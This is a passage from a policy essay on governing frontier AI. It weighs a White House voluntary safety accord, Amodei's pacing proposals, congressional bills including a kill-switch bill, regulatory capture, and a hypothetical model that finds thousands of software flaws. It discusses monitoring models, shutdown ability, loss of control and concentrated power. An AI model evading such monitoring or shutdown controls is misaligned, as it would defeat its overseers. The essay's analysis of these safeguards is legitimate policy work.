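David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had a better reply, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". In his post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. But Senator Adam Schiff thinks companies that put safety first risk falling behind the others, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Sacks is right that two companies could agree more easily than twenty, but competition law may forbid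 such an agreement, and Google and the Chinese developers are close enough to benefit if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down.

#### The White House accord of 29 September

The administration chose voluntary commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the signatories as Trump, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train frontier models:

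1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking that nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it again.
4. A committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* points out that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given companies until 31 December to hire auditors.

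The accord sets no limit on pace. It could catch a careless company, but it is a poor defence against a chief executive who wants power, because the auditors report to the company's own board.

#### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises what they would require:

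- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Evaluators work inside companies with access like that of employees.
- A powerful new model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to develop its successor.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

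The waiting period is the most direct limit on an intelligence explosion. It gives people time to study each generation of AI before it starts work on the next. The principles also cover internal use, so they would apply to models that a company never releases. Those models matter most for a takeover by the company's leaders.

Anthropic has already adopted a weaker version. According to Freedom Bunker, it waits 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

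On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Under their plan, developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

#### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December, Congress had three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

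| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Regulator can limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs such as computing power |

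Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the regulator forbid fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican backer. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a big change from the summer, when the package that produced the original FRONTIER Act would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

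WLRN describes two further proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems, including by cutting off users. Developers of open-weight models could not do that, so the bill, depending on its wording, might impose the kind of restriction that Nvidia, Microsoft and others opposed in their July letter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently.

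#### Regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. He mainly argues that safety rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. A $10 million audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a single new trunk carrier. The column also criticizes Amodei's September essay for not mentioning companies' liability for harm.

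Amodei has since answered some of this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as writing that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. His earlier proposal would test only models above a threshold of computing power. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model can also afford a $10 million audit. But the threshold would also exempt small models that criminals can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note.

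The people who do the checking might be captured too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares embedded evaluators to the accountants Arthur Andersen, who failed to restrain the energy company Enron. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Voluntary evaluators also lack the government power that bank supervisors have. The SAFE AI Act partly answers this objection by using government staff, though the government would have to pay them well enough to stay. Companies have also withheld some of the access they promised evaluators, thezvi writes, because they have trade secrets to protect.

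Giving regulators more power renews the fear of government control. Sacks predicts that officials with power over releases would use it to censor opinions they dislike, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Congress could limit that risk. Amodei would let the government block a model only because of danger from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up the other three. Senators negotiating another bill want to let companies challenge a block in federal court. But a case can take months, and a wrongly blocked company might lose its place in the market before it won.

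#### Whether a slowdown would fix the leaders in place

A pacing rule can preserve or shrink the leader's advantage. Suppose two companies each need six months of work with their newest model to build the next one, and the follower is three months behind. If both must wait three months before using a new model for research, the leader finishes its next model after nine months and the follower after twelve, so the gap stays at three months.

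Suppose the wait applies only to a model that is better than any rival's. The follower can start work immediately, and both finish after nine months. This version would do more to prevent concentrated power, although the closer race might tempt both companies to cut corners. It would also let foreign rivals catch up faster.

If American companies delayed each new model by a full 90 days and Chinese companies did not slow at all, two to four delays would use up a lead of six to twelve months. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead first, through tighter chip controls and better security. Those measures give China more reason to distrust an invitation to slow down together, but China hasn't cut off all cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

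#### Why some people want a ban

Supporters of a ban doubt that 60 or 90 days would be enough to make superintelligence safe. A ban that worked everywhere would also prevent anyone from using superintelligence to seize power, while pacing would only delay that risk. A conditional ban would last until developers showed that they could build superintelligence safely, which would put the burden of proof on them rather than on regulators.

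A ban would be hard to write and harder to enforce. The bill from Sanders and Casar covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Frontier models already do that on many tasks, so a strict reading might forbid products people use now. A country that secretly broke a worldwide ban would have no rivals at the frontier, which would make the reward for cheating unusually large. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which are hard to hide, but they would have more trouble detecting a better method that needed fewer chips.

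Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose the benefits, and believes that developers can make AI safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. A verified worldwide pause would address the fear of authoritarian states, but the benefits would still be lost. Someone who thinks developers cannot yet make superintelligence safe would expect to lose little benefit by pausing.

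### One hacking model under all six proposals

An example with invented numbers shows how the proposals would work. On 1 January, a company in State A finishes a model that quickly finds 12,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals, banks and armies use around the world. Engineers can repair 1,000 a month if someone reports them. A company in State B, a rival of State A, will have an equally good model on 1 July, and six months later anyone will be able to download one. Both governments, other companies and State A's public hospitals want the first model now.

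| Proposal | Who gets the model, and when | When hospitals get help | Flaws left when State B has an equal model | Who could most easily abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | State A's government, in January | As repairs arrive; they never get the model | 6,000 | State A's leaders |
| Coalition of democracies | State A and its allies, in January | Early, if the coalition gives hospitals priority | None, if allies raise repairs to 1,500 a month and chip controls delay State B until September | State A's leaders, and allied governments |
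| Several developers and equal access | State A's companies, courts, legislature, opposition and hospitals, in January | January | 6,000, or 10,000 if someone leaks the model to State B after two months | Any holder, though the others can investigate |
| Defenders first | Hospitals and software makers in January, everyone else a year later | January | 6,000 | The developer, whoever chooses the defenders, and users who resell access |
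| Deterrence | Each state, when it builds its own | Late or never | 12,000, if State A keeps the flaws secret as weapons | Both governments |
| Pacing | The developer in January, customers once the regulator approves | As repairs arrive, then the model after approval | 6,000 if only State A slows down, none if State B also waits until next January | The developer and the regulator |

*Except under deterrence, the holders report every flaw as soon as the model finds it.*

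State B's companies have to wait for their own model under all six arrangements, but its hospitals benefit from State A's repairs because they use much of the same software. Only an international project would give both governments the model in January. Neither could use a head start against the other, but both could attack third countries while all 12,000 flaws were open.

The speed of software repairs matters at least as much as who gets the model. If engineers could fix 2,000 flaws a month, they would finish by July under every arrangement in which the holders report the flaws they find. Hospitals also have to install the repairs, and many can't switch off a scanner or records system whenever an update arrives. If installation takes two months, State A's hospitals would still have 8,000 open flaws in July instead of 6,000.

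State A's government may be tempted not to report the flaws, because every repair protects its hospitals but also removes a way into State B's military networks. The temptation is greatest under deterrence and a national project, where the people who decide whether to report a flaw may also want to use it. A law could require them to report every flaw in software that hospitals use, but somebody outside the government would need an equally good model to check that they had.

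Pacing would help most if it began after the company had found the flaws and before State B could find them. Slowing down earlier would leave the flaws unrepaired, except those that weaker models could find. If State A's company delayed training by a year while State B's company carried on, State B would have the model first and decide whose hospitals to warn about the flaws.
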